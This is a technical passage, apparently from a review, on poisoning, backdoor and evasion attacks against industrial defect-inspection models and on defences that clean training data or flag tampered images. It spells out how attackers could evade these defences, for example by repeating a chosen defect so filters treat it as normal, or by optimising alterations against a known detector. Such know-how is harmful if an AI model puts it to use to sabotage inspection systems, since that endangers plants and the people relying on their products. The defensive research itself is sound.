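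The poisoned frames may well lie that far from the clean ones. Training does not require the model to distinguish between two videos of undamaged parts, but it does require a response to the light strong enough to outweigh the crack. If the videos differ noticeably in brightness or surface finish, however, k-means may split the class by video. The poisoned frames would then fall into one of two nearly equal groups, and the size check would pass the class as clean.

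Ordinary labelling mistakes would be harder to isolate as a group. If 200 mislabelled frames shared no trigger and showed cracks at many stages, they might be scattered between the two classes.

In the clean-label version of the attack, the lit frames are half of the sound class. K-means might separate them perfectly, but two groups of equal size look like a clean class. Retraining wouldn't expose them either, because a new model would also classify those frames as sound. A person might still notice the bright spot by comparing the average picture of each group, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

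Cleaning the data could also do damage. If the limit on poisoned frames were set at 200, the spectral method would remove 300 frames from each class. That is a small loss from the 8,200 labelled as sound, but a sixth of the 1,800 still labelled as cracked. Tamang's 35% rule could be worse, flagging about 540 genuine cracks if the cracked class happened to split 70 to 30, as some of Chen and colleagues' clean classes did.

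*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) tries to protect natural groups by leaving a class alone if its smaller group makes up more than 35% of the class. But the exemption doesn't apply to a class more than 1.5 times the median size. The median of 8,200 and 1,800 is 5,000, which puts the limit at 7,500, so the sound class would be too large to qualify.

### Testing what a group does to other pictures

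CCA-UD, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, doesn't judge a group by its size. It compresses the feature vectors to two numbers each and groups them with DBSCAN. For each group *C* with label *i*, the program then calculates how far the group's average feature vector lies from the average for verified pictures *V* with the same label:

$$\beta = \text{mean}(C) - \text{mean}(V_i)$$

It adds *β* to the feature vectors of verified pictures from the other classes and counts how many the model now assigns to class *i*. If the group is poisoned, *β* should contain the model's internal response to the trigger. Adding it to the features of a cracked weld would then make the model classify the weld as sound. If the group is just a different product variant, *β* should have little effect.

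The method found 96.6–98.3% of the poisoned digit images, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean ones. On face images, which vary more within each class, it found 98.8% of the poisoned ones with almost no false alarms. It also worked on images of clothes when the labels were correct.

CCA-UD needs a small set of trustworthy images from every class. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* describes this kind of requirement as a common weakness of methods for cleaning training data. It is less of a problem for a factory, where staff can take parts off the line and examine them directly, although rare defects may be hard to collect.

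The test for misclassification could be too sensitive for inspection. In the face experiment, the program treated a group as poisoned if adding *β* changed the classification of as few as 5% of the verified pictures. More than 5% of real defects may be borderline, so a natural group of exceptionally clean-looking parts could cause enough of them to be classified as "good" to raise a false alarm.

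### Looking for poison early in training

A network often learns a trigger sooner than it learns ordinary features. Shi, Guo and colleagues (April 2026) use this in *CSC* (Cluster Segregation Concealment). They take the feature vectors after each of the first ten passes through the training data, pool them across classes, compress them and group them with DBSCAN. A group is suspicious if it is not the largest and contains either only one label or every label. They then give the suspicious images a new label of their own and retrain the final layer, so that the trigger leads to this extra class.

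The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small everyday photographs. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 96.6% to 0.02%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The table compares how well three methods found the poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures. Each cell gives precision, then recall, for detecting poisoned pictures rather than defects.

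| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Cluster Segregation Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, wrong labels (BadNets) | 14%, 38% | 37%, 81% | 100%, 95% |
| Slight warping, wrong labels (WaNet) | 4%, 13% | 25%, 97% | 99%, 96% |
| Brightness pattern, correct labels (SIG) | 1%, 31% | 5%, 57% | 100%, 94% |
| Altered features, correct labels (CL) | 2%, 10% | 1%, 14% | 100%, 99% |
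| Faint pattern, some labels correct (Adap-Blend) | 17%, 65% | 61%, 81% | 98%, 85% |

The older methods did especially badly when the labels were correct. Even when activation clustering found nearly all the warped pictures, three-quarters of the pictures it flagged were clean.

The rule for suspicious groups looks risky for inspection data. A network that learns the welding task quickly could soon place sound and cracked frames in separate groups. The cracked group would be smaller and contain only one label, so the program would treat it as poison and relabel the cracked frames. The same could happen to a second product variant. Shi and colleagues also describe the rule inconsistently, since in another passage they treat every group except the largest as suspicious.

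A plant would have to decide what to do with parts that the model assigns to the extra class. The low attack success rate means that the model no longer outputs the attacker's chosen label, but it may still miss the defect. Stopping the part and calling an inspector would be sensible, and would also warn the plant that somebody was using the trigger.

### Checking labels with models that haven't seen them

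A label-error check looks for pictures whose labels disagree with an independent prediction. The program divides the training set into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and has it classify the fifth. It repeats this with a different part held out each time, until every picture has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. The program then lists the pictures whose labels received a low probability, and a person examines them. A picture labelled as sound but given a 0.97 probability of being cracked belongs near the top of the list.

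Whether this finds the welding attack could depend on how the program divides the data. If it assigns frames at random, about 160 of the 200 poisoned frames will be in the training data each time. The model learns the backdoor from them, so it classifies the other 40 as sound, which matches their false labels. If the program keeps each video together, it holds out all 200 poisoned frames at once. The model has then not been trained on the light paired with a wrong label, so it should recognise most of the cracks, unless the light itself hides them. A factory should therefore divide its pictures by video, production batch or labeller.

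A check for wrong labels can't expose clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned images are labelled correctly. It may also flag correctly labelled defects that have too few training examples for the model to recognise. These false alarms are tolerable if a person reviews the flagged images, but deleting them automatically could remove the only examples of a defect.

For an object detector like the one in the steel study, the program would also have to compare predicted boxes with labelled ones. A confident prediction where the training data have no box could reveal that a defect's box was deleted, and a predicted box much larger than the labelled one could reveal that the label was shrunk. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that defences designed for whole-image classification don't automatically work on object detectors.

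### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A plant that buys a finished model may never see its training images. Neural Cleanse, a test from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model instead. For each class *t*, it searches for a pattern *P* and a mask *m* that make the model assign clean pictures to that class:

$$\min_{m,P}\; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot P),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

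The mask determines which pixels the pattern covers, and the last term penalises a large mask. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the program suspects a backdoor. It measures how unusual each mask size *s* is by comparing it with the median:

$$A_t = \frac{\lvert s_t - \text{median}(s)\rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median of the distances from the median, and a value of *A* above 2 counts as an outlier.

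This calculation cannot work with two classes. If the mask sizes are 5 and 60, the median is 32.5 and both sizes are 27.5 away from it. The MAD is then also 27.5, so *A* is 1/1.4826, or 0.67, for both classes. Any two different sizes give the same result, so the test never raises an alarm.

Three classes, as in the Philips logo task, are barely enough for this test. If the pattern sizes are 5, 40 and 60, the smallest has an *A* of only 1.2, so the test misses it even though it is one-eighth the size of the next. If the sizes are 30, 40 and 42, the smallest has an *A* of 3.4, which is a false alarm caused by the other two sizes happening to be close together.

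Some inspection classes also naturally take a smaller added pattern to trigger than others. Drawing a small scratch on a good part can make a sound model call it defective, so a small pattern that triggers "defective" does not show that the model has a backdoor. A single small pattern that makes the model classify all kinds of defective parts as good is much more suspicious, because a pattern would normally have to cover the defects to do that. A plant could search only for this kind of pattern and compare its size with the sizes found for models trained on verified images.

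This would still miss some backdoors. Abbasi and colleagues report that tools for reconstructing triggers work against fixed patches but work poorly when the trigger changes with each image.

### Blending pictures to see if the answer changes

STRIP, also from 2019, checks each new picture while the model is in use. It blends the picture with several clean ones and records the model's answers. An ordinary picture should give varied answers as other objects show through, while a strong trigger should keep forcing the same answer. STRIP measures the variation as average entropy over *N* blends:

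$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_c p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives class *c* for blend *n*. With two classes, *H* is 1 if the model gives each class a probability of 0.5 for every blend, and about 0.08 if it gives every blend a 0.99 probability of being good. STRIP flags pictures with a low *H*.

On a production line, most clean pictures show good parts. Blending two of them will often produce a picture that still looks like a good part, so *H* may be about 0.08 for an untampered picture too. A defective part with a trigger would get a similar value. The plant would then have to accept false alarms on a large share of its good parts or set the threshold so low that STRIP caught nothing.

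Blending with pictures of known defects might work better. The model should sometimes label a genuine good part "defective" because the defects show through, while a part with a trigger should stay "good". But blending makes a scratch fainter, so the model may overlook it. The plant would need to test this on its own parts before relying on it.

Models that outline defects pixel by pixel may need a different test. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted STRIP to such models by calculating the entropy of each pixel and combining the results into one score per image. The adapted test detected the attacks poorly, as did the study's other methods for finding poisoned images.

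## What if defective parts are hidden among the examples of good ones?

An anomaly detector such as PatchCore has no defect labels to falsify, but it relies on every training picture showing a good part. If some pictures show defective parts, by accident or by design, the training set is *contaminated*, and the detector may learn to accept those defects.

### What one stored defect does

PatchCore passes a part if every patch in its picture lies close enough to some vector in the memory bank. Suppose one training picture of a supposedly good logo shows a broken letter, and the letter's vector enters the bank. The distances below are invented and use the threshold of 4 from the earlier logo example. In each picture, every patch except the most unusual one lies within 2 of a good vector.

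| New part | Most unusual patch: distance to nearest good vector | Same patch: distance to stored broken letter | Score with clean bank | Score with contaminated bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good print | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Same letter broken | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Smeared ink | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The broken letter now has a match at distance 1, so the part's highest distance is 2, from an ordinary patch, and the part passes. The smear still fails because a stored defect lowers the distance only for defects that resemble it.

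PatchCore's greedy selection makes the problem worse because it favours unusual vectors, such as the broken letter's. *SoftPatch* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on MVTec AD with 10% contamination, using the same defects in training and testing. PatchCore's AUROC was 0.683 with its usual selection and 0.896 when it kept a random 1% of the vectors. But random selection is a poor remedy, because it lowered the AUROC from 0.992 to about 0.911 when the training data was clean.

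### How SoftPatch filters the training pictures

SoftPatch adds a filter to PatchCore:

1. Extract the feature vectors as usual and group them by position, so that the top left patch of one picture is next to the top left patches of all the others.
2. Give each vector an outlier score within its group.
3. Pool the scores from all positions and discard the 15% of vectors with the highest ones.
4. Build the memory bank from the rest, and store each vector's outlier score with it.
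5. At inspection, find the nearest stored vector and multiply the distance by that vector's outlier score.

Jiang and colleagues tried three outlier scores. The simplest is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The second fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to the vectors at each position and measures how far each one lies from the centre. The third, the *local outlier factor* (LOF), gave the best results. It compares the density around a vector with the density around its neighbours:

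$$\mathrm{LOF}_i = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(i)} \rho_b}{\rho_i}$$

Here *N_k(i)* is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of vector *i*, with *k* set to 6, and the density *ρ* is roughly 1 divided by the average distance to those neighbours. If defect-free patches typically lie 2 apart, their density is 0.5 and their LOF is about 1. If a patch showing a lone broken letter lies 6 from its neighbours, its density is 1/6 and its LOF is 3, so the filter would probably discard it.

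The multiplication in step 5 is meant to compensate for defects that the filtering misses. If a new defect lies 2.5 from a stored vector with an LOF of 1.8, its score is 4.5 and the part fails. This step made almost no difference in testing. At 10% contamination, with the same defects in both sets, the AUROC was 0.984 without it and 0.982 with it. SoftPatch's protection therefore depends on discarding the right vectors before it builds the bank.

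### Discarding regions or whole pictures

Most of a defective part looks normal. Suppose a training set has 250 pictures with 784 patches each, and 25 of the pictures show a defect covering 5% of the image. The defects account for about 980 of the 196,000 patches, or 0.5%. Deleting the 25 pictures would remove 19,600 patches, 95% of which show normal material. *Isolating to Harness* (2025) warns that losing such data weakens the model's representation of normal parts, so that good ones start to fail inspection.

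SoftPatch falls far short of this ideal because it always discards 15% of the vectors, about 29,400 in this example. Jiang and colleagues compared it with a filter that deleted the most suspicious 15% of whole pictures before running PatchCore. The picture filter achieved an AUROC of 0.935, and SoftPatch achieved 0.982. Both discarded the same share, so SoftPatch's advantage must come from which material it discarded rather than how much. The two filters also used different scoring methods, which may explain part of the gap.

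### The overlap test

MVTec AD's training set has no known defects, so researchers studying contamination add defective pictures from the test set to it. In the *no-overlap* version, they remove those pictures from the test set. In the *overlap* version, they leave them in, so the detector has to reject defects that it learned as normal.

The table gives the AUROC at 10% contamination. PaDiM is an anomaly detector that fits a Gaussian at each position. *SoftPatch+* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results in the last column, where the training copies were rotated by up to 3 degrees and shifted by up to 3% of the image size.

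| Inspection model | No overlap | Overlap, same pictures | Overlap, altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | 0.943 | 0.740 (smaller network) | 0.850 |
| PatchCore | 0.984 | 0.683 | 0.778 |
| SoftPatch | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| SoftPatch+ | 0.982 | not tested | 0.976 |

PatchCore seems hardly affected when the defective images hidden in its training set don't also appear in the test set. Jiang and colleagues explain that the defects in MVTec AD vary widely, so a stored defect rarely matches one in the test. A hidden defect is dangerous only when a similar one turns up later.

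A rough calculation may explain PatchCore's drop in AUROC when the defects added to the training set also stay in the test set. MVTec AD has 3,629 good training pictures and 1,258 defective test pictures, so 10% contamination puts around 30% of the test defects into the training set. If PatchCore gave all of those lower anomaly scores than every good part and detected the other 70% as well as before, its AUROC would be about 0.7 × 0.992, or 0.69. The reported value is 0.683, so PatchCore apparently misses the defects it has stored but still detects the rest well.

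The overlap test is closer to a deliberate attack. A supplier whose worn mould leaves the same mark on every casting only needs the detector to miss that mark, and can hide examples of it among the "good" pictures. But the test exaggerates the danger by using identical pictures, because a later casting will never match a stored one pixel for pixel. In another test by Jiang and colleagues, PatchCore's AUROC recovered to 0.848 when they added noise and blur to the training copies, and to 0.950 when they rotated the copies. An attack would work better the more closely the defect repeats, and a fixed camera and steady lighting would help the attacker.

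Some evidence also comes from accidental contamination. Jiang and colleagues found many small scratches in the supposedly clean training images for one of the three products in BTAD, a public dataset. On that product, SoftPatch scored 0.934 and PatchCore scored 0.871.

### SoftPatch+ and higher contamination

LOF is accurate when defects are rare but becomes less accurate as they become common. The Gaussian score is less accurate when defects are rare, but its accuracy falls less as they become common. SoftPatch+ combines them by ranking all the vectors under each score and averaging the two ranks. It also keeps two memory banks, one for deciding whether a part passes and one for outlining defects. It discards 15% of the vectors for the first and 50% for the second, because a few stored defect patches do more harm to outlining. The extra work slows inspection from 17 pictures a second to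 12.

Wang and colleagues tested contamination of up to 40% on MVTec AD, using overlap with altered copies.

| Filter | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PatchCore) | 0.773 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.239 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.843 | 0.700 |
| Gaussian | 0.926 | 0.923 | 0.918 | 0.911 |
| LOF (SoftPatch) | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.945 | 0.902 |
| LOF and Gaussian (SoftPatch+) | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.950 |

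PatchCore falls far below chance because almost every test defect has a near copy in the bank, while the pictures of good test parts are new and have none. PaDiM also lost accuracy as contamination rose, but less than PatchCore. The Gaussian filter assumes that the same part of the product always appears in the same place, so it scored only 0.465 at 10% contamination on screws, which lie at different angles.

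A rate of 40% is extreme for a factory. Wang and colleagues justify it with a report that 38.5% of products are faulty in some applications, but they cite a survey of mislabelled training data, which provides little evidence about defect rates on production lines.

In *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026) report a much milder effect on Real-IAD, another collection of product pictures with its own contamination procedure. PatchCore's AUROC fell only from 0.913 to 0.881 at 40% contamination. The contrast with 0.239 on MVTec AD suggests that the share of defective pictures matters less than whether the hidden defects resemble the ones the model later has to detect.

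MeDS builds 100 memory banks, each from a random 10% of the vectors, and averages the distances to all 100 banks. A rare defect is missing from most of the banks, so its average distance stays high. MeDS then trains a network on these scores and refines it on the pictures that look cleanest. On MVTec AD with 40% contamination and overlap, MeDS scored 0.992, compared with 0.936 for SoftPatch in the same test.

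### Other ways to clean or correct

*Latent Outlier Exposure*, by Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), uses suspected defects as a lesson instead of discarding them. It gives the model two losses. The normal loss *L_n* is low when a picture looks normal, and the anomaly loss *L_a* is low when it looks abnormal. At each training step, the program ranks the pictures by

$$S_i = L_n(x_i) - L_a(x_i)$$

and treats the top share *α* as defects. It trains on those with the anomaly loss and on the rest with the normal loss. A softer version trains on the suspects with half of each loss, in case some of them are good.

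The user has to guess *α*. On CIFAR-10, a guess that was off by 5 percentage points lowered AUROC by at most 1.4 points. Wrongly treating good examples as defective can do more damage, because the method then pushes them away from the normal ones. On surveillance video with 20% contamination, the standard version scored 0.596, while a model trained as if all the data were normal scored 0.760.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the method on clothing pictures, 30 tables of non-image data and MVTec AD. With 10% contamination on MVTec AD, it raised the AUROC from 0.942 to 0.959, compared with 0.974 for clean training data. They created the hidden defects in that test by adding strong random noise to the feature vectors of test defects, instead of using real pictures. The noise scatters the vectors, so any two are unlikely to be alike.

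Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber (2023) judge each training sample by what it contributes. They train many models on overlapping portions of the data and calculate

$$S_i = (\text{average error on } i \text{ without } i \text{ in training}) - (\text{average error on } i \text{ with } i \text{ in training})$$

Leaving out one normal sample changes little, because many others resemble it. Leaving out an unusual one makes the model much worse at predicting that sample. The tests used recordings of fans, pumps, valves and slide rails, and simulated data from aircraft engines, but no photographs. For pumps with moderate background noise and 12% contamination, a simple model's average precision (1 means that every fault ranks above every normal sample) rose from 0.71 to 0.99.

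Another cleaning method, Bopeto, uses measurements from the start of training to find likely anomalies. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each sample and then reconstructs it, for only ten iterations. After each iteration, they measure how closely the reconstruction matches the original. They expect the match to fluctuate more for anomalies, so they calculate the standard deviation of its changes and use an isolation forest to remove samples with unusual values.

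Most of the test data come from network security, with some heart recordings, card payments and images, including MVTec AD and VisA. The method kept at least 90% of the normal samples but performed poorly once contamination passed about 23%. Its benefit for inspection is unclear because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For one model on MVTec AD, one table shows an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.66 both before and after cleaning, while another shows a gain of 0.16.

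Two more methods leave the contaminated pictures in the training set. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) corrects a trained model's scores with evidence gathered during inspection, and includes a test on real industrial data. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) adds a few correctly labeled real defects to the training set, using pictures from MVTec AD and VisA.

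### Many copies of one defect

All these experiments imitate accidental contamination. The researchers draw defects at random, often from several types, and sometimes add noise to vary them further. An attacker would choose a single defect and could add many copies of it. Masakuna and colleagues name deliberate poisoning as a threat, but they add randomly chosen anomalies. None of these studies reports a test with many copies of one chosen defect.

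Repetition matters because most of the methods treat rarity as the sign of a defect. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection*, describing normal data as consistent and anomalies as sparse and diverse. Repeated copies of one defect don't fit this assumption because they are neither sparse nor diverse.

The calculation below applies three of the scores to the broken letter. It assumes 250 training pictures and a defect that always appears in the same place, at a distance of 1 from its copies and 6 from anything without a defect.

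| Training patch | Distance to nearest neighbour | LOF | Average distance over MeDS's random banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken letter, 1 picture | 6 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Broken letter, 7 pictures | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Broken letter, 20 pictures | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sound patch | 2 | 1 | 1.8 or more |

Two copies of a defect defeat the nearest-neighbour score, since each is the other's neighbour. Seven defeat LOF, because each copy's six nearest neighbours are then the other six. Seven copies are less than 3% of the training set, far below the 40% that SoftPatch withstood in the random test. The weighting at inspection would not help, because a stored vector with an LOF of 1 counts as fully trustworthy. Averaging over random banks takes more copies to defeat, but with 20, most banks contain at least one, and the defect scores as more normal than sound material. The later stages of MeDS might still detect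 it, though they also rely on normal patterns being the most common.

The Gaussian score weakens more gradually. Copies pull the average towards themselves and widen the spread, so a group that makes up a share *p* of the vectors at one position can't have its centre farther from the average, measured in standard deviations, than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This limit is 5.9 for seven copies in 250 pictures and 3 for 25 copies. SoftPatch+ averages this score's rank with LOF's, so once the copies have ordinary LOF scores, their average may be too low for the filter to discard them.

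Latent Outlier Exposure and Bopeto would probably also struggle with a defect that appears many times in the training data. A network trained on many copies of the same defect learns to treat it as normal, so Latent Outlier Exposure ranks it as less suspicious. In Bopeto, near-identical pictures should fluctuate by nearly the same amount and form a dense group, which an isolation forest is unlikely to flag.

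The method of Ulmer and colleagues would fail if the copies were spread evenly, because leaving one out would still leave the others in. It could succeed if a whole group were left out at once, as happened in their tests, where faults occurred in continuous periods and each model trained on one stretch of time. A plant could do the same by building a memory bank from one supplier's pictures and using it to score another's. If only one supplier had added broken letters, they would have no match in the other supplier's bank and would score 6 again.

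This check would also flag legitimate differences between suppliers, such as a new product variant. The method in *TailedCore* (2025) can make the opposite mistake. It is designed to keep rare kinds of good product from being discarded as contamination, so it sometimes keeps defects that look like a rare product. A person could usually tell a new variant from a broken letter by looking at pictures of a few parts from each flagged group, but might need the parts themselves if the defect is too faint to see in the pictures.

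## Can methods built to find product defects also reveal attacks?

An anomaly detector might notice a tampered image because, like an image of a defect, it differs from normal images of good parts. These detectors have the advantage of learning from normal images, without needing examples of attacks. Researchers have tested the idea on street scenes, military vehicles and house numbers, with mixed results. The closest evidence from product images is a study that measured how uncertain an anomaly detector became under attack.

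A plant can't rely on a defect detector to reveal attacks on that same detector, because the attacker keeps altering the image until its score looks normal, as in the PGD tests on PatchCore. The plant would need a separate attack detector, or at least a different score.

### Local defects and thinly spread noise

A scratch is also small and stands out against its surroundings, while an evasion attack may change every pixel slightly. The invented example below compares the two on a plain grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The scratch is vertical, one pixel wide, 100 pixels long and 90 levels brighter than the background. The attack randomly brightens or darkens each pixel by a fixed amount. The table gives the squared difference in brightness between each pixel and its right-hand neighbour.

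| Picture | Largest squared difference | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch, no attack | 8,100 | 25 |
| No scratch, noise of 8 levels | 256 | 128 |
| No scratch, noise of 2 levels | 16 | 8 |

A method that scores an image by its largest value, as PatchCore does with its distances, detects the scratch well. The average detects the stronger noise better, but the weaker noise raises the average less than the scratch does. The analogy to PatchCore is only rough because PatchCore compares features instead of pixels.

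*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) uses a more refined measure of how sharply brightness changes across a picture. On a standard test photograph of peppers, with changes of up to 16 levels, FGSM raised this measure to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its normal value, and PGD raised it to about twice. A smooth change of the same size moved it by less than 1%, so an attacker who fooled the model with smoother changes could escape notice. A test on one photograph also doesn't measure how often the method would raise false alarms on brushed metal or woven fabric, which are already rough. A fixed camera should help, because the plant could compare each picture's value with the usual value for that product.

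### Poisoned pictures of street scenes and vehicles

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried to find poisoned training images for object detectors. The attacker pastes a small patch into some pictures and changes their labels. The researchers tested four anomaly detectors from industrial inspection, found them inadequate, and built their own method, also called AutoDetect. It works in five steps:

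1. Train an autoencoder on ordinary photographs.
2. Have it reconstruct some clean pictures from the collection under examination, and measure the error at each pixel.
3. Average the errors over every square area of 25 by 25 pixels.
4. Fit a normal distribution to these averages.
5. For each new picture, find the area with the largest average error, and flag the picture if that value is too high for the distribution.

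The score for a picture *x* is therefore

$$q(x)=\max_{a}\;\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i\in a}e_i(x)$$

where *eᵢ* is the reconstruction error at pixel *i*, and *a* runs over all the square areas. The autoencoder has seen few things like the attacker's patch, so it should reconstruct the patch badly.

Each test picture appeared twice, once clean and once with a colourful patch at a random position. The patch was plainly visible and covered 0.6% of the picture. Half of the test set was therefore poisoned, probably a far larger share than a plant would face. The table gives the AUROC for telling poisoned pictures from clean ones.

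| Method | Built to find | Everyday scenes (MS COCO) | Everyday scenes (VOC2007) | Military and civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | Patches | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| PAD | Patches | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM | Product defects | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| PatchCore, CFA and EfficientAD | Product defects | about 0.5 | not tested | not tested |

AutoDetect did well partly because its areas were the same size as the patch. When the patch shrank to 20 pixels across, it filled 64% of an area and the AUROC fell to 0.802. At 15 pixels it filled 36%, and the AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Using smaller areas helped, but the AUROC for a patch 10 pixels across was still only 0.632 at best. High-contrast checkerboards were the easiest patches to detect, and a picture of a banana with a white border was the hardest. A soft spot of light, like the one in the welding attack,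 might therefore be hard to detect too. Liezenga and colleagues don't expect the method to work well on attacks that don't use a patch.

The recommended threshold is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. It flags a picture if its worst area scores worse than 95% of the areas in clean pictures, so about 5% of clean areas exceed it. A picture of 320 by 320 pixels contains 87,616 overlapping areas, so most clean pictures should contain at least one that exceeds the threshold and be flagged. Yet the reported accuracy at this setting is 95% on VOC2007. Perhaps the researchers fitted the distribution to the worst area of each picture instead of to all areas. This doesn't affect the AUROC figures, which don't depend on the threshold.

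### Why a factory might get better results

The poor results for PatchCore and PaDiM are weak evidence of how they would perform in a factory. PatchCore needed more than 100 GB of memory on the everyday scenes, so Liezenga and colleagues gave it only 5% of the training pictures and kept 1% of the resulting vectors. PaDiM got 10% of the MS COCO pictures. A memory bank that small can't represent every street, kitchen and animal, so many areas of clean pictures look unfamiliar too, and the attacker's patch doesn't stand out.

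These methods were designed for nearly identical pictures, like those from an inspection line. A colourful square on a metal casting would lie far from everything in PatchCore's memory bank and should get a high anomaly score. None of the TNO pictures showed factory parts, so this remains a prediction.

A plant could use PatchCore this way to check its training pictures. Staff would build a memory bank from pictures of parts they had examined by hand, then score the remaining pictures and look at the most unusual ones. For the vehicle pictures, AutoDetect needed only 99 clean examples to set its normal range. The check wouldn't distinguish an attacker's patch from a real defect, but neither belongs among the pictures of good parts, so a person should review both.

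### Ten students and a teacher

In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, Rojas (2025) adapted a defect-finding method to detect evasion attacks. A *teacher* network turns each small region of a picture into a feature vector. Ten smaller *student* networks learn to reproduce the teacher's vectors, using only ordinary pictures. In the original method, the students fail to match the teacher on a scratch because they never learned the teacher's vectors for scratches.

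Rojas used the same kind of network for the teacher as for the classifier under attack. An alteration that misleads the classifier should then also change the teacher's output in ways that the students can't follow. At each position, the program measures the students' average error *e* and their disagreement with one another *v*:

$$e=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\lVert S_n-T\rVert^2,\qquad v=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\lVert S_n-\bar S\rVert^2$$

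*T* is the teacher's vector, *Sₙ* is the vector from student *n*, *S̄* is the students' average and *M* is 10. The program rescales both measures using clean pictures, adds them, and averages the sum over the whole picture. Averaging suits an attack spread thinly across the picture, whereas a small defect would contribute little to the average.

Rojas tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and two collections of everyday pictures. The main measure was the area under the detection curve up to a false-alarm rate of 20%. A perfect detector scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02. The table shows results for a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of eight levels. For comparison, it includes a detector that uses *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the average after allowing for how the features normally vary together.

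| Images | Classifier's accuracy under attack | Student–teacher score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3.4% | 0.185 | 0.157 |
| Small everyday pictures (CIFAR-10) | 0.4% | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| Larger everyday pictures (ImageNet) | 0% | 0.023 | 0.154 |

On ImageNet, the attack fooled the classifier every time, and the student–teacher method did only slightly better than guessing. The Mahalanobis detector did much better, but it had the advantage of training on examples of FGSM attacks. On the digits, the attack was easy to detect but barely harmed the classifier. At 32 levels, it cut the classifier's accuracy to 22%, and the student–teacher method still scored 0.200.

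Rojas suggests that student models have more difficulty learning from more varied pictures. If so, the method would suit a factory with a fixed camera and one product, where pictures vary less. But students trained only on good parts would also react to real defects, since the original method was built to find them. Training them on confirmed pictures of both good and defective parts might help, although a new kind of defect could still look like an attack.

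### When the attacker knows the detector

An attacker with a copy of the student–teacher detector can try to fool it and the classifier together. The attack looks for an alteration *δ* that maximises

$$L(x+\delta)-\alpha\,A(x+\delta)$$

where *L* is the classifier's loss, *A* is the attack detector's score, and *α* sets how much effort goes into staying hidden. Rojas tried 12 values of *α*, with 20 steps and a limit of about 26 levels. The attack counted as successful if it fooled the classifier and avoided an alarm from a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate.

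At the most effective *α*, the attack failed against every detector on the digits. On house numbers, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the student–teacher method and almost always against the others. On both collections of everyday pictures, it usually succeeded against every detector. According to the thesis's abstract, only the student–teacher method stayed robust on two of the four collections, but all the detectors stayed robust on the digits.

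The 20% figure may also be too low, because the attack used only 20 steps from a single starting point, compared with the 1,000 steps used on PatchGuard. Trying all 12 values of *α* already took about 100 seconds per picture, which would be too slow to do live on most production lines, but an attacker who could prepare a picture in advance wouldn't face that limit.

### Unusual pictures and overconfident models

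Other detectors of unusual inputs have similar trouble. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 methods designed to recognise pictures unlike a classifier's training data. They judged all 16 inadequate against attacks, although two that use Mahalanobis distance worked in some cases. On ImageNet, one of those two had an AUROC of 0.9995 against PGD but only 0.529 against FGSM. A method that measures the distance to the nearest training pictures, much as PatchCore does with patches, scored 0.557 against PGD.

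Several methods that rely on the classifier's confidence had an AUROC below 0.01 against PGD. They nearly always scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones, probably because PGD had made the classifier extremely confident in its wrong answers. A plant could flag unusually high confidence as well as low confidence, but an attacker who knew this could stop altering the image once the classifier's confidence reached a normal level.

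Lorenz and colleagues observe that these methods tend to do well on natural changes or on attacks, but rarely on both. A factory must handle both, because new lighting or a different batch of material can also make a harmless picture look unusual.

### Rising uncertainty in a few-shot detector

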